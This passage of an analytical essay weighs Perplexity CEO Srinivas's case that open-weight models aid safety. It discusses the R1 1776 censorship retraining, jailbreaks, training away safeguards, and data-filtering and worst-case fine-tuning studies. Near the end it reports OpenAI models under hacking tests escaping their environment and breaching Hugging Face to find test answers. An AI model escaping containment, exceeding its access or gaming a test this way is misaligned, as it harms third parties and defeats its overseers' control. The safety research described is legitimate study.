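At full precision, with 16 bits per weight, this model refused none of the politically sensitive Chinese topics. After the researchers compressed it to 8 bits per weight, it refused ten groups of these topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer. Rager and colleagues had found the same skipped reasoning in nearly every refusal by DeepSeek's version, so these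 refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training.

The likely cause is that fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, and storing the weights at lower precision can round some of those changes away. If so, Perplexity's training had suppressed the refusals without fully removing them.

This also affected customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's API had been serving the compressed version, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after it released R1 1776. Compression is common, so anyone who builds on open weights could make the same mistake unless they test the exact version that customers will use.

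The researchers did not test the full-size R1 1776, which has 671 billion parameters, so the study does not show that it had the same fault. But the result matters to people who use compressed copies, and the model's download page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, lists twelve compressed versions. Perplexity later removed R1 1776 from its own product but could not recall the copies others had already made.

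### Whether "uncensored" means neutral

Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but its test supports only the narrower claim that the model answers questions the original avoided. The judges rated answers for evasion, not balance, and a model can answer every question about Taiwan while presenting only one side.

Perplexity also chose topics that one government censors, not subjects on which American models might be evasive or slanted, so the retraining gives no reason to expect R1 1776 to be neutral about American politics. The retraining did not remove refusals in general either. The compressed version that Rager and colleagues tested still declined requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, as Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

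*DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a post on a personal blog, went further, calling the model a "high-tech Trojan horse" that replaces one form of censorship with another. The evidence does not support this. Answering from a particular point of view is different from refusing to answer, and showing censorship would require examples of facts that R1 1776 suppresses. The post makes a more defensible claim that a company's choices can shape a model politically, whatever the company intends. Perplexity could have answered much of this criticism by publishing its training examples. A better test of neutrality would use matched questions about different governments and have people with different politics rate the answers.

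Because R1 1776 has open weights and an MIT licence, anyone who thinks it leans towards Washington can retrain it, just as Perplexity retrained R1. But few users have the money or skill to retrain a model of this size, so most will get the views of whichever company trained it last.

### Perplexity's interest and its own record

Perplexity decides whether to host a model itself by comparing the cost with what outside APIs charge, according to an undated *Spotlight* from NVIDIA, which sells chips to Perplexity and has invested in it. At the time, Perplexity was running more than 20 models at once, including three sizes of Llama 3.1, and used smaller models to route requests among them. It estimated that it saved about $1 million a year by hosting the models for a single feature, the follow-up questions it suggests after each answer.

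Open models also give Perplexity more bargaining power with the closed-model suppliers it still pays. This interest explains Srinivas's view but doesn't make it wrong. His practical claim is that a company can turn someone else's base model into a competitive product without paying for pre-training, and outsiders can judge that from the products. Perplexity's record supports the claim for web search, where the model can retrieve information it lacks. The claim is less convincing for harder work, since Perplexity chose Claude Opus 4.6 to coordinate tasks in Computer.

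Perplexity has used open-weight models much more than it has contributed to them. It released R1 1776 but kept the weights of Sonar, the model it built its search service around. This is consistent with the argument Srinivas made to Fridman, which was about access to base models. He never said that every company should publish what it builds on top of them.

Perplexity has also come to depend on Chinese developers. In 2023 its open base models came from France and the United States. By April 2026 it was planning to answer all its default traffic with a model built on Qwen. Three months later it signed the industry letter against premature restrictions on open models. Perplexity might need a different base for the next version of its main product if such restrictions passed, even if it could keep using its existing Qwen weights.

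## Whether wider access makes dangerous models safer

Srinivas thinks that if a model is dangerous, more people should be able to examine it, because they will find ways to misuse it sooner than a small team inside one company would. Engineers can then build defences, and companies with closed models can use the results too.

He made this case to Wolfe in March 2024 while explaining why Zuckerberg gives Llama away. He introduced it as Zuckerberg's argument and admitted that people might doubt Zuckerberg's motives, but by the end he seemed to be speaking for himself. He said nobody should warn that AI could go badly wrong and then ask the public to trust "four or five people" who have billions of dollars and close ties to Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

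Three months later, on his podcast, Lex Fridman brought up LeCun's view that open source is the way to keep AI safe, and called it controversial. Srinivas agreed with LeCun. If something is dangerous, he asked, "wouldn't you want more eyeballs on it versus fewer?"

Fridman replied that some of the people looking at open models will be malevolent and could do harm quickly or on a mass scale. He was describing other people's fears as much as his own, and he still thought open source seemed the best way forward for now. Srinivas answered that if more people are looking, they will find misuse faster and build "the right guardrails against it too".

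This answer is incomplete, because attackers also learn faster when more people examine a model. Openness helps only if defenders can act on what they find before attackers do, and their fix limits what attackers can do.

### Why a model is harder to fix than a program

Programmers have long said that if enough people read a program's code, any bug will be easy for someone to find and fix. A reader who spots a mistake can send in a correction, and users then install the new version. Finding and fixing flaws both work differently in AI models. Nobody can spot a flaw by reading billions of weights, so outsiders have to run the model and test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says wider release makes it more likely that somebody finds a harmful flaw, but "this is not guaranteed".

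The bigger difference between ordinary software and open-weight models is in how well flaws can be repaired after release. A bank that patches its server is safer because a thief has to get past the bank's own copy of the software. But someone who wants to misuse a model runs their own copy and has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined people can get it from someone who kept a copy. Companies that built products on the model inherit its flaws, and the developer can't make them install a corrected version.

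People who have the weights can also train the safeguards away, much as Perplexity trained R1 to answer political questions it had avoided. Most users lack the skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. A company that trains a model on its own harmless data can also weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

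Srinivas's argument works better for defences outside the model. If researchers show that a model can help someone order dangerous DNA, the companies that make DNA can screen their orders more carefully. That protects people no matter which copy of the model the customer used.

### What outsiders can find through an API

Srinivas told Fridman that nobody would have found all the problems with misuse, particularly jailbreaks, if every model had been closed. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. His claim overstates how much their discovery depended on open models. People were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT within weeks of its launch in late 2022, before Meta had released the first Llama, and they needed only the chat window. Testers still find many jailbreaks this way. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated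 attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

Other discoveries do depend on weights. A researcher who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used open models to automatically find prompts that drew out forbidden answers, and some of those prompts also worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. This supports Srinivas's claim that work on open models can benefit closed ones. It also helps attackers, and the 2026 safety report lists it among the risks of open weights.

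Researchers also need the weights, or a developer's cooperation, to test whether a safeguard survives further training. The outside study of R1 1776, one of Perplexity's own models, is a good example of Srinivas's argument. The researchers found refusals that Perplexity had missed in the compressed version, and the company fixed its API.

A developer can give auditors and vetted researchers the same access without publishing the weights. That would let more people inspect the model while keeping out most of those Fridman described. But the developer usually chooses who gets in, so Srinivas's complaint about insiders who say "trust us" would still partly apply.

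### Bans, theft and fake news

Srinivas told Wolfe that blocking people from a powerful technology makes them more eager to get it. He mentioned a Chinese engineer at Google, whom US prosecutors had just charged with stealing AI secrets. The case shows that closed companies can leak, but not that secrecy made the engineer more eager to get the technology. Stealing a model is much harder than downloading one. According to the 2026 safety report, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

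He also doubted that someone could simply download a model and flood the internet with fake news. He said they would need a cluster of chips and the skill to run the model, and would then have to get past the many existing defences against bots. He thought improving those defences was better than banning open models.

Many of these defences should work whichever model wrote the text, since a website can block accounts that behave like bots. But watermarking is harder to enforce with open weights. A company that serves a closed model can put a hidden watermark in its output, while Tse and colleagues note that people who run their own copy of a model can leave it out. The loss is only partial, because people can also remove watermarks from the output of closed models.

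Few prominent people in the industry defend an outright ban on open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his company had never advocated one, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Similarly, according to the 2026 safety report, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Srinivas's argument is about dangerous models, where he and the critics of open weights disagree most.

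### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If people can train safeguards away after release, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to keep some of the harmless flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

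The researchers then tried, as an attacker might, to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards that developers add after the main training run usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards that the team had added to other models after training. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

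Despite the filtering, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second safeguard helped with that, but nothing the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the test used fairly harmless multiple-choice questions in place of real weapons knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that someone able to run a hundred steps of training could cheaply run thousands, but they thought good training data would be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

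This study supports Srinivas's view that openness helps safety research, because the team published its models for others to examine. But it also shows a limit to outside scrutiny, because the most durable safeguard the team found is one the developer has to add before release. Outsiders who discover a danger in a published model can't filter out what it has already learned, so their work mostly helps make later models safer.

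### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a near-final version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it before the model's release. It was to be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

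They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its other abilities. They then trained it for biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and separately for hacking.

The biology training worked to some extent, but the model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the biology-trained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with browsing. To estimate what browsing could add to an open model, the team also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which they understood to be built on R1.

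After practising hacking on 264 security exercises, the model improved slightly at most on professional-level ones and could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what was already possible. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the model.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published unfavorable results about its safety training. It justified the release by how weak the model was and by what people could already get elsewhere. The team had also cut some of the biology material in the training data by about half, with no clear effect on the model's ability. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more and got a strong effect. Removing only some of the dangerous material may therefore not be enough, though the two studies used very different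 models and tests.

Wallace and colleagues and the 2026 safety report both point out a flaw in comparing a new model with existing ones. Each release may add only a little risk, but the next developer then compares its model with a more dangerous baseline. After several releases, the total increase could be large. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

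### The Hugging Face breach

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From there it collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events.

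The team first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and they didn't have to send the credentials in the log to another company.

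On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

This is the best evidence so far that open weights can help defenders. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* argued that the breach complicated the claim that open models are riskier for cybersecurity. That's fair, since the attack came from closed models and an open one helped investigate it. But Hugging Face needed a capable model that would process attack commands, not "more eyeballs" on GLM-5.2. A criminal might want GLM-5.2 for the same reason.

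A closed provider can also help defenders by giving approved security teams a less restricted model. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. This helps in an emergency only if the defender has applied beforehand and the provider has agreed. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, advised others to have a model ready on their own machines, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

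Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to contain it. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have done this only to its own copy.

### Whether the argument still holds for models that can hack

When Srinivas gave his two interviews in 2024, the obvious dangers of a chatbot were bad advice and large amounts of convincing text. A person usually had to act on what the model wrote, which gave defenders some time. The agent that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions by itself and used flaws that defenders did not know about. Once a model like that is public, attackers may be able to do serious damage very soon after finding a new way to misuse it.

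OpenAI's results for gpt-oss are less reassuring now for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed at hacking because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix those weaknesses, and a year later OpenAI's models could break into a real company. Open models trail closed ones by months, so they will probably have comparable abilities before long. Filtering may not help much, because hacking uses the same programming skills that customers want.

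Better models also help defenders find and repair flaws. But if a developer publishes a powerful model without warning, attackers get it on the same day as defenders and can search systems for flaws before defenders have repaired them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Some of them work at Z.AI, which followed a version of this approach with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. Vetted security partners tested it first. Z.AI then offered it more widely through an API and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This keeps much of what Srinivas wanted from openness while giving defenders a head start.

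Srinivas does not appear to have revised his safety argument since 2024. In the same interview with Fridman, he said he didn't think people needed to worry much about "AIs going rogue and taking over the world". In the July breach, OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked another company without anyone asking them to, though this was far from a takeover. Perplexity signed the July industry letter three days after OpenAI's announcement. His earlier warning about DeepSeek, which The American Bazaar reported, was about what a model tells its users, not what someone might do with it.
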